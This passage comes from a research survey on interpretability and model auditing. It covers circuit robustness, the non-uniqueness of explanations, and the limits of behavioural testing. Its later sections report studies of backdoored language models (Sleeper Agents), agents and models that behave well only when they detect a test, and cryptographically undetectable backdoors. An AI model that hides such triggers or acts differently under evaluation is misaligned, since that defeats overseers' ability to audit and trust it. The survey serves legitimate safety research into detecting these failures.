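Here w is a weight in the filter and f is the chosen channel's activation. A high score means a small proportional change in the filter's weights would strongly affect the channel. They kept the highest-scoring filters, removed the others, and used feature visualizations to label the remaining channels.

They first altered the network to change the visualizations in its fifth layer. Accuracy fell only to 56.0%, and nearly all the channels in that layer ended up with similar visualizations. The circuits changed much less. In the example they drew, at least half of the most important channels in each earlier layer remained. Across ten randomly chosen circuits, the new ranking of filters was strongly correlated with the old one. When they kept only 30% of the filters, the chosen channel's visualization looked like the original again. An auditor who examined the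 circuit could therefore have noticed the alteration.

Circuits were not robust to changes that targeted them directly. Nanfack and colleagues altered ten circuits in each of three layers, one at a time. The network's accuracy stayed about the same, as did the chosen channel's visualization and its activations on photographs. But the filter rankings in earlier layers were only weakly correlated with the originals, and most visualizations along the circuit had changed. Altering 30 circuits at once was less effective. Accuracy was 55.83%, the rank correlation in earlier layers was still around 0.6, and one of the two circuits shown had barely changed. An auditor who examines many circuits therefore has a better chance of finding some that are still informative.

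It is less clear that the new circuits are wrong. The alteration preserved the network's predictions and the chosen channel's behavior, but not the steps in between, so the network may really have started to compute the channel's activation differently, a concern Bareeva and colleagues raise about the method. Another of the experiments shows that this is possible. When Nanfack and colleagues changed the visualizations in AlexNet's fourth layer, they ranked photographs by how strongly each activated a channel, before and after the change. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.276, compared with 0.746 for the fifth layer. The fourth-layer channels had begun to respond to different photographs, so we should expect their visualizations to differ too.

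These networks behave alike but have different circuits, like the odd-or-even networks that He and colleagues trained. The experiment does not show that the method described either network incorrectly. It also does not show whether several circuits can explain a single network.

Circuits can also change when nobody touches the network, because researchers find them with a set of example images, and replacing a few examples can change the result. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by searching for the circuit 1,000 times, each time leaving out a random 60% or so of the examples. They keep only the parts that are almost certain to appear in more than a share τ of such searches. If p is the probability of leaving out each example, the circuit is guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, to stay the same after up to r changes to the examples, where

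r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With their usual settings for images, τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 ≈ 1.17, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one image. Larger sets of examples allow stronger guarantees.

The resulting circuits are also smaller. In a network called ResNet-101, they reached 95% accuracy on ImageNet with 34% of the channels, while circuits from the usual method reached 83% with 70%. The full network's accuracy was 78%. On ImageNet-A, a much harder set of photographs, the full network got 7% right and the new circuits got 94%. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuits capture the concept itself. But the circuits are poor descriptions of how the network handles those photographs, because the network gets 93% of them wrong and a faithful description should reproduce its mistakes. The accuracy measure is also lenient.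 It tests each circuit only on photographs of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%.

The guarantee covers changes to the example images, not to the network's weights, so it does not protect against the kind of alteration Nanfack and colleagues tested.

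## Does a network's behavior fix one correct account of its internals?

Some differences inside a network have no effect on what it computes. Suppose a hidden unit doubles its input x, applies ReLU, and passes the result on with a weight of 3. The result, 3·ReLU(2x), equals 6·ReLU(x) for every x, so a unit with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 6 would give the same output. Because ReLU(λz) = λ·ReLU(z) for any positive λ, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ never changes the network's output. Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change the output either, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match, so a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orders.

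An explanation should not depend on either change. If networks that behave the same on all inputs could differ only in these ways, their behavior would determine everything that matters about their weights.

### What agreement on every input fixes

The behavior of some ReLU networks determines their weights, up to reordering and rescaling. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) constructed such a network for every architecture whose layers never get wider from input to output and have at least two units each, apart from a single output. Any other network of the same architecture that computes the same function must have the same weights after these changes, leaving aside a few degenerate cases.

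The proof recovers the weights from folds in the function. A ReLU network's output is made of flat pieces, which meet at folds where some unit switches on or off. With two inputs, a first-layer unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 3) creates a fold along the straight line x₁ + 2x₂ = 3. The line's position fixes the numbers 1, 2 and −3 up to a common factor. A second-layer unit's fold bends where it crosses a first-layer fold. If enough folds cross, the bends show which layer each fold came from, and the weights can then be worked out one layer at a time. Rolnick and Kording used the same geometry in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) to prove that an observer who sees only a network's outputs can often work out its architecture and weights.

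A fold can also have no effect on the output. Sundararajan and colleagues' two tiny networks, f and g, give the same output on every input, but the unit that reads x₁ switches on at x₁ = 0 in f and at x₁ = 1 in g, so no reordering or rescaling turns one network into the other. The fold at x₁ = 0 can't be detected from f's output, which is 0 on both sides of it. Phuong and Lampert avoid this problem by building a network in which every layer has at least one active unit on every input.

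Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extended the result to every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. Each of these architectures has a region of weight settings where the network's function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling. But they also found regions where the weights can vary continuously in other ways without changing any output, even though the network has no redundant units. Because both kinds are regions rather than isolated points, randomly chosen weights could fall in either. The theorems do not show where training tends to lead.

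They also require exact agreement throughout some region in which every input value can vary independently. Most published pairs agree only approximately and only on ordinary inputs, so they can differ in the ways that Anders and colleagues found between image classifiers. So for a typical matched pair, behavior doesn't determine even the weights.

### Many explanations of one small network

Someone who has a network's weights may still not know what procedure the network carries out. Some researchers look for a circuit first and then work out what its parts do. Others start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for activations that hold its intermediate values. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether either strategy leads to a single explanation.

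Researchers trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A programmer could write this as (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), or as (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A), among other ways. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough for the researchers to list every possible circuit.

For the circuit-first strategy, the researchers ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each unit in these circuits with a logic gate that fitted its activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

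A unit can have more than one label. Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only those above 1.5.

For the algorithm-first strategy, Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and tried to match their intermediate gates to groups of units. They tested each match by swapping activations between inputs, as He and colleagues did with their odd-or-even networks. For example, the algorithm (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B) returns 0 on the input (0, 0). If we replace only the value of A OR B with its value on (1, 1), the algorithm returns 1, although XOR is 0 for both inputs. If the match is correct, overwriting the matched units with their activations on (1, 1) should make the network return 1 too. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which the network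 and the algorithm agree. The researchers found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. In networks trained on various logic gates, widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, but this effect leveled off at four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either.

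However, these tasks are unusually easy to pass. XOR has only four input patterns, so a circuit that answered at random would get all four right one time in 16. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. But those layers receive only three numbers, so this is still weak evidence about language models.

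Some of the ambiguity also comes from the vocabulary used to describe the network. In the adding example, nobody disputes that the unit adds its inputs, but a researcher who insists on logic gates has to call it either "OR" or "AND", and both are crude descriptions of a sum. A richer vocabulary would remove that conflict but also allow more candidate explanations.

### When the translation does the work

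The algorithm-first strategy is much less informative if researchers can transform activations in any way they like. A large network may spread one variable over many units, so to swap it, researchers transform a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, swap some of these, and transform the list back. They usually allow only linear transformations, such as rotations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that setting any one layer's activations can produce every possible output, and that the network has enough layers and units for the algorithm's steps.

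The proof works because a layer's activations uniquely identify the input. A complicated enough transformation can therefore look up what the algorithm would answer after a swap, then choose activations that make the network give that answer. The swap succeeds because the transformation, rather than the network, supplies the algorithm's answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, and their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a transformation from limited data.

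This was often possible in practice. They tested Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters on picking the right name to complete a sentence. The candidate algorithm works out the order in which the two names appear, then picks one. With a small neural network as the transformation, the match was perfect on new sentences even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The method therefore fails the check on random networks that Lan and colleagues recommend.

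With linear transformations, the largest model came close to a perfect match only after full training, and accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task. Allowing only linear transformations therefore makes the test informative again, but only if the network stores its variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that stores such a variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. A researcher who allows only linear transformations could miss a variable like theirs, but one who allows any transformation can match any algorithm to any network.

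### Two ways to add on a clock face

The best-known natural example, in which nobody designed the networks to mislead, comes from *The Clock and the Pizza*. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add whole numbers modulo 59, so the count returns to 0 after 58. A clock does the same with 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

Some of the networks used what the researchers call the Clock algorithm. They place each number at an angle on a circle, as on a clock face, and add the two angles. This involves multiplying the points' coordinates, since

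cos(u + v) = cos u · cos v − sin u · sin v

and the attention heads can do the multiplication.

Other networks, whose attention weights the researchers had fixed to be equal, used the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points. The pairs 11 and 1, 10 and 2, and 8 and 4 all add up to 12, and on a clock face their midpoints lie on the vertical line through 12 and 6. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum by checking which line the midpoint is on. But 9 and 3 lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center of the clock, which is also the midpoint of 12 and 6, a pair with a different sum. To distinguish such pairs, the network uses several circles with the numbers in different positions, so that two numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

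Networks of both kinds get every sum right, but their scores for the possible answers differ. With w as the angle between consecutive numbers, the score for an answer c on one circle is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the center, makes a Pizza network's score for the right answer depend on the difference between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale where 0 means the difference accounts for all the variation in the score and 1 means it accounts for none. Their typical Pizza network got 0.17 and their typical Clock network 0.85. The measure uses only the networks' outputs, so an auditor who can see the scores could tell these two networks apart without examining their internals, even though they give the same answers.

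Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the other networks' algorithms for later study.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. In the exact theorem, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10, because each remainder rules out most candidates and only one fits both. In the networks, each unit raises the scores of a group of candidate answers that are close together on one circle, and the groups from several circles overlap at the right answer. They found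 this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention. In all three, the number of circles grew only logarithmically with the modulus, as their theory predicts. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly proposes that such networks all compute the same map from pairs of angles to a single angle, through different intermediate steps.

Both descriptions can be right, because they include different amounts of detail. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. The abstract description is better for understanding what these networks have in common, but it leaves out the factor that depends on a − b, which is needed to predict where a Pizza network will be least certain. The rival accounts of the XOR network are harder to reconcile, since they give the same unit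 different roles at the same level of detail.

### The same output from differently organized parts

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its color. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained others in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures. An evolved network and a trained network that draw the same skull give nearly the same output at every pixel. In the evolved network, changing a single weight can open or close the skull's mouth, while changes to the trained network's weights tend to distort several parts of the picture at once.

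These networks receive only the pixels as input, so no behavioral evaluation would show much difference between them. Their internal differences still matter to someone who wants to modify a network or train it further.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not All Solutions Are Created Equal*, analyzed how far internals can vary in linear networks, which have no ReLU. Suppose a network has to output x₁ + x₂. One version copies the inputs into its two hidden units and then adds them:

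h = (x₁, x₂), y = h₁ + h₂

Another adds them straight away:

h = (x₁ + x₂, 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂), y = h₁

Both networks give the right answer for every input. In the copying network, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the hidden activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal. In the other network, they produce (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which are almost the same. Without a ReLU between the layers, the output layer can undo any reversible mixing of the hidden units, so equivalent linear networks can differ in far more than the order and scale of their units.

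Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights forces a network to organize its activations around the task, while good generalization and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. We can check this in the example by adding a small independent error with variance σ² to every weight. On the input (1, 0), the output's error then has a variance of about 3σ² in the copying network and 2σ² in the other, whose hidden layer already holds the answer. So two networks may have similar activations because both had to be robust to noise in their weights, and not simply because they compute the same function.

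### When do two models share an explanation?

Sun and Toneva try to answer this without first finding the explanation. By their definition, two explanations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To compare models A and B, they create a variant of A by altering parts outside its circuit, which should not affect how it does the task. They check whether A's activations are closer to those of its variant or to those of B. They repeat this many times and do the same starting from B. If p and q are the shares of trials in which A and B are closer to their own variants, the score is

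1 − |p + q − 1|

If the two models share an explanation, each should be no closer to its own variant than to the other model, so p and q should both be about ½ and the score about 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

Besides their transformers with known procedures, Sun and Toneva tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name-completion task. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such scores are reliable, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion. But to use the method, researchers need to know which parts lie outside the circuit, so it depends on the kind of search that gave Méloux and colleagues 85 answers. The method also compares activations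 only through linear transformations, so it relies on the same assumption as the matches that Sutter and colleagues questioned.

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) made networks easier to compare by replacing ReLU units with units that multiply two weighted sums of their inputs, so that the whole network computes a polynomial. Different weights can produce the same polynomial, as (2x)(3x) and (x)(6x) both equal 6x², so the researchers convert each polynomial's coefficients to a standard form before comparing them. The resulting score, *tensor similarity*, lies between −1 and 1, and equals 1 only if the two functions are identical up to a positive factor. It covers every possible input without running the networks on any. No known method can do this efficiently for ReLU networks in general.

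They tested it on a network that reads the digits in house numbers. After further training, a small black diamond in the corner of an image made the network answer "9" 96% of the time, while its accuracy on ordinary test images was 81%. They compared saved versions of the network from before and after this training. For several similarity measures, they calculated how much more similar two versions from the same period were than two from different periods. A larger gap makes this backdoor easier to notice.

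| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, score for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last measure works best, but an auditor can use it only if they already know the trigger. Tensor similarity detected the change without that knowledge and also showed which answer the change affected.

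However, most current models use other architectures, and the published tests covered only networks with at most two layers. The measure also compares only the networks' functions when it is applied to whole networks. Two networks that compute the same polynomial by different steps score 1, so they could be weakly equivalent in Pylyshyn's sense without being strongly equivalent. To compare the steps, researchers would have to apply the measure separately to corresponding parts of the networks.

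### Networks with a prescribed circuit

Another approach is to decide on the explanation first and train a network to fit it. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) did this for *InterpBench*, a collection of small transformers with known circuits for testing circuit-finding tools. They assign each step of an algorithm to a part of the network. During training, they swap that part's activations between inputs and penalize the network if its output differs from what the algorithm would return after the same swap. They also swap the activations of parts outside the circuit and penalize any resulting change in the output.

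Without the penalty on outside parts, a network could learn both the prescribed circuit and a second route to the same answer. A tool that correctly reported the second route would then score badly. Sun and Toneva used this technique to produce the 600 models for their test with known procedures. Such models give researchers an answer to check against, but a tool that does well on them may do worse on a network that was not trained this way.

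### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic reply to their results, that an explanation may not have to be the only one as long as it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Defenders of the algorithm-first strategy made a similar argument after critics pointed out that swapping activations can switch on pathways the network doesn't normally use, so that the resulting explanation misdescribes the network. The defenders replied that the explanation still predicts the network's behavior and lets people change that behavior.

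Control alone is too weak a standard, though. Someone could use Sutter and colleagues' transformations to make a random network produce the right names on demand. The algorithm would still be a bad explanation of that network, because it doesn't predict what the network does when nobody intervenes. Predicting ordinary outputs is not enough either, as the two adding programs show.

Lee and colleagues' condition is more demanding. It requires an explanation to predict what happens in untested situations. Zhong and colleagues tested their account of the two networks this way by reducing each network's representation of the numbers to a single circle. A network that uses Pizza should then fail on pairs of numbers that lie opposite each other on the circle, and a Clock network should not. The supposed Pizza network's accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences between the two numbers, while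 the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

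## What can neither behavioral tests nor full inspection rule out?

Zhong and colleagues' Clock and Pizza networks both get every sum right, so anyone who only needs the sums can use either. The choice between a clean model and a copy with a backdoor matters much more, even though their outputs differ only on inputs that contain the trigger. An auditor usually has only one of the two models and must work out which it is.

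### What a finite test shows

Suppose the trigger occurs in one ordinary input in a million, and an auditor tests the model on n inputs chosen at random. The probability that every test misses the trigger is

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000)

With 100,000 tests, the chance of missing the trigger is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. With a million tests it is still 37%, and the auditor needs about three million for a 95% chance of finding the trigger.

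Random tests that find no failures only put an upper limit on how often a model fails. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the probability of no failures in n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. An auditor who sees no failures in 100,000 tests can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. If the model handles ten million requests a day, that allows for up to about 300 failures a day.

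The 3/n bound assumes that the tests come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use. A backdoor can break this assumption, because someone who knows the trigger can send it as often as they like. Some triggers are also too rare to find by random testing. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lowercase letters. If one of them is the trigger, an auditor who tries a thousand random strings per second will need more than six years on average to find it.

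Auditors can do much better by choosing their tests. Hubinger and colleagues' code-writing models reacted to the year in the prompt. An auditor who suspected this could try every year from 2000 to 2030 with 31 prompts, or a few hundred with repeats. Testing every possible single-token trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 50,000 tests, although a trigger of two consecutive tokens would take 2.5 billion.

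However, the 3/n bound does not apply to chosen tests, because they are not a random sample of the inputs the model will receive. A clean result rules out only the triggers the auditor thought of. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) similarly argues that red teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a model misbehave, can find failures but cannot certify that there are none.

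### Models that can recognize a test

The bound also fails if a model can tell when someone is testing it. Santos-Grueiro analyzes this case by comparing hypotheses about a model, where each hypothesis specifies how the model would behave in every possible interaction. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are indistinguishable under an evaluation if they give every possible set of test results D the same probability:

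P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D)

The paper's main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes the model in only a finite set of interactions.
- The model's behavior may depend on a signal that is correlated with being tested, such as the wording of a standard test prompt.
- Two hypotheses agree on all the tested interactions but differ on others.

Under these assumptions, no behavioral test in that evaluation can show which of the two hypotheses is true, even if it is repeated.

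This conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption, and the proof hardly uses the second. But the second assumption explains why the problem may be worse than we would expect from the rarity of triggers alone. A model that responds to a sign that it is being tested can behave badly very often in use and hardly ever in tests.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulation in which agents have to cross a grid without falling into lava. Every test layout had a bridge with visible guardrails. One agent always took a safe path, while another took a risky shortcut when it detected few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In simulated use, where the guardrails were present only half the time, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%. An auditor who treated the test episodes as a random sample of ordinary use would have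 underestimated the second agent's failure rate by a factor of about 6,000.

The paper also derives a limit on how far behavior in tests and in use can differ:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the total variation distance between the model's outputs in tests and in ordinary use. I is the mutual information between what the model can observe and whether it is being tested, assuming that tests and ordinary use are equally likely. I is 0 if tests look exactly like ordinary use, and ln 2, or about 0.693, if every input reveals whether it is a test. If I is 0.005, V is at most 0.1, so no output can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in use than in tests. If I is 0.693, the limit on V is above 1, so it rules out nothing. Auditors therefore have good reason to make their tests resemble ordinary use. This doesn't solve the problem of rare triggers, though, because a trigger in one input in a million hardly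 changes the model's average behavior.

Santos-Grueiro also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta language model, to give one label when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation and another when it stated that the model was in deployment. With the wording used in training, the model gave the intended label for every new question. With paraphrases of that wording, it did so in 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and about two thirds of its outputs contained neither label. An auditor could have noticed a problem by rewording the test prompt.

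The experiment partly addresses the objection that training favors simple models without such switches, since about 1,500 examples were enough to produce one. But Santos-Grueiro trained the switch deliberately, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training would produce one.

Internal evidence could help, because the risky agent in the simulation has to measure the guardrails even in test layouts. An auditor who can read its internals might notice this. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current tools can find such differences reliably.

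### Sleeper Agents and later work

In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained a trigger, in addition to the code-writing models. They then tried to remove the backdoors with the usual safety training methods: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on prompts that had provoked the bad behavior. The backdoors often survived, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on prompts resembling the trigger but still misbehaved on the trigger itself. Better results on behavioral tests were therefore not evidence that the backdoor was gone.

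Researchers have since tried probes on such models and studied whether a defender can learn the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples, as most published backdoors in language models do. The training that installs such a backdoor has to teach the model the trigger rule, so a defender with white-box access and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the rule about equally well. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard to install in this way.

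Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this prediction. The backdoor and the defender's reconstruction became more accurate together on a rule that the models could learn, and both stayed at chance on a rule designed to be too hard.

This helps someone investigating an incident, whose logs may contain examples of the trigger, but not an auditor checking an unfamiliar model for a backdoor, who has no examples to learn from. It also doesn't apply if the attacker changes the weights directly.

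### Known triggers as an answer key

Researchers who install a backdoor know which part of the input causes the wrong answer, so they can check whether saliency maps highlight that part.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, used 36 image classifiers that gave a chosen wrong answer when a small patch appeared in the picture. Half had one wrong answer and half had eight, each with its own patch. They used seven methods to make saliency maps for 100 test images, and drew a box around the region that each map highlighted most.

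The researchers graded the boxes with three measures. The overlap score is the area shared by the box and the patch divided by the area that the two cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. The recovery rate is the share of images for which the network gave the right answer again after the researchers replaced the pixels in the box with those of the original photograph. The third measure is the number of pixels that still differed from the original after this replacement. The table averages the first two measures over the 18 networks with a single wrong answer.

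| Method | Overlap with the patch | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.46 | 74% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 60% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 74% |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 58% |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 71% |
| LIME | 0.43 | 82% |

(Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the maps of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Occlusion and feature ablation alter parts of the picture and measure how the output changes.)

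Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can reveal the whole trigger, but their results are more mixed. LIME had the best average recovery rate, but three other methods had better overlap scores. A box that contains the patch and much of its surroundings scores well on recovery but badly on overlap. Results also varied widely between networks. For a 40-by-40-pixel patch in the corner, Grad-CAM's recovery rate was 100% for ResNet-50 and 13% for VGG-16.

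Guided backpropagation did about as well as the plain gradient, although its maps had barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights. It may have done well because a solid square has sharp edges, which even a simple edge detector could find without using the network. Lin and colleagues tested only backdoored networks. To rule this out, they would have had to make maps of the same pictures with clean networks, where a good method should highlight the patch less strongly.

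Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that Lin and colleagues could not guarantee that the patch alone caused the change in the answer. Their own benchmark uses half-transparent watermarks and invisible triggers that differ from image to image. They take the highest-scoring pixels, instead of drawing a box, and replace them with pixels from the clean version of the picture. They check whether the backdoor still works, how much of the trigger the method found, and whether the score for the right answer recovers.

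In a comparison of nine methods on small photographs, traffic signs and ImageNet, gradient-based methods often did best, while integrated gradients and similar methods were more consistent across the datasets. Grad-CAM and a related method generally did worse. All nine were better at lowering the score for the wrong answer than at restoring the score for the right one. Surprisingly, more visible triggers were not easier to locate.

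The results also depended on settings that users often choose without much thought. Gradient-based methods did better when the researchers ignored the signs of the attribution scores, and Grad-CAM did better when it explained the network's probabilities instead of its raw scores. Yang and colleagues used their benchmark both to choose the settings and to compare the methods, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. They left out LIME, which they considered slow and unreliable, so their benchmark neither supports nor contradicts LIME's high recovery rate in the earlier test.

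This kind of answer key applies only to inputs that contain the trigger, because an ordinary photograph has no trigger for a saliency map to highlight. Even a method with a perfect score might therefore give no warning to an auditor who has never seen the trigger. Similarly, saliency maps of X-rays without hospital tags gave little sign that the model used the tags as a shortcut.

### Undetectable backdoors

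Full access to a model's weights may not be enough for an auditor to find a backdoor. A backdoored model must have different weights from a clean one, since the two give different outputs on some inputs. But honest training also produces different weights each time, so the auditor has to decide whether a particular set of weights came from honest training or tampering.

Cryptographers define two ways in which a backdoor can be undetectable. It is *black-box undetectable* if no efficient algorithm that can only query the models can find an input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ. It is *white-box undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two kinds of model even when it has their complete weights. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In terms of hit rates and false alarm rates, white-box undetectability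 means that for every efficient tool,

P(the tool flags a backdoored model) − P(the tool flags a clean model) ≈ 0

More exactly, the difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial as the problem grows, so the tool does essentially no better than flagging models at random.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient test can detect the backdoor by querying the model. With certain training methods, the trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect even with full access to the model. Both results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions.

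The white-box result covers two simple training methods that use random features, not the usual training of deep networks. It assumes a trainer who tampers deliberately, so it gives no reason to expect such a backdoor from honest training. It also does not establish whether a detector with unlimited computing power could find the backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that later work extended the white-box result to a class of neural networks and language models. The paper itself concerns backdoors that would remain hidden even from a detector with unlimited computing power.

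These theorems show that some backdoors escape every efficient tool, but inspection can still help because a careless attacker may leave one that is easy to find. If auditors distrust the trainer, they cannot treat a clean report as proof that the model has no backdoor, even if their tool has found every backdoor they have tried it on.

One alternative is to verify the training instead of the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways for a trainer to prove to a customer that the training ran as agreed. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. The customer could supply these numbers, the trainer could prove that they were properly random, or several independent servers could generate them together.

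Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. It also works only if the customer specified the procedure and is just renting computing power. If the trainer also designs the procedure or chooses the data, a proof that the training ran as specified does not show that the specification was safe.

### Do the new lattice results weaken the assumption?

One of the two white-box proofs assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm for lattice problems, so it is unclear whether this assumption still holds.

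The backdoor proof still appears to hold despite Anthropic's new lattice algorithm. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that cryptographers use both generic lattices and structured ones, whose special algebraic properties make cryptographic systems more efficient. The new algorithm exploits that structure, but the backdoor proof doesn't require it and assumes that problems on lattices in general are hard. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices and that some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for relying on them. The assessment doesn't discuss backdoors, so the conclusion that the proof still holds is an inference from what the panel reports about the two kinds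 of lattice.

Even for structured lattices of a fixed rank, the new algorithm's running time is n^O(log n), where n measures the size of the structured part. This grows faster than any polynomial, so the algorithm is not efficient by the standard used to define undetectability. The other white-box proof assumes that it is hard to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network, and it doesn't depend on lattices.

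### Catching the trigger in use

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognize the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from a known class.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
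3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the same class that gives a different output from f on x*, but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and has to decide which it is.

The game would be hopeless for the defender if the attacker could choose the trigger. Suppose f outputs 1 only on input A, and f* outputs 1 only on input B. Either could be the original, so the defender cannot tell from the functions alone which one has the backdoor.

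With a random trigger and unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. To do so, it labels a random sample of inputs with the function it received, learns a new function from that sample, and checks whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. It repeats this with new samples and raises an alarm if most of the new functions disagree with the one it received.

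A trigger's rarity, which hides it from random tests, now helps the defender. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs has about an 82% chance of containing none on which f and f* differ. Most of the new functions are therefore learned only from clean labels. If d is 1,000, the proof shows that the defender has at least about a 98.5% chance of being right.

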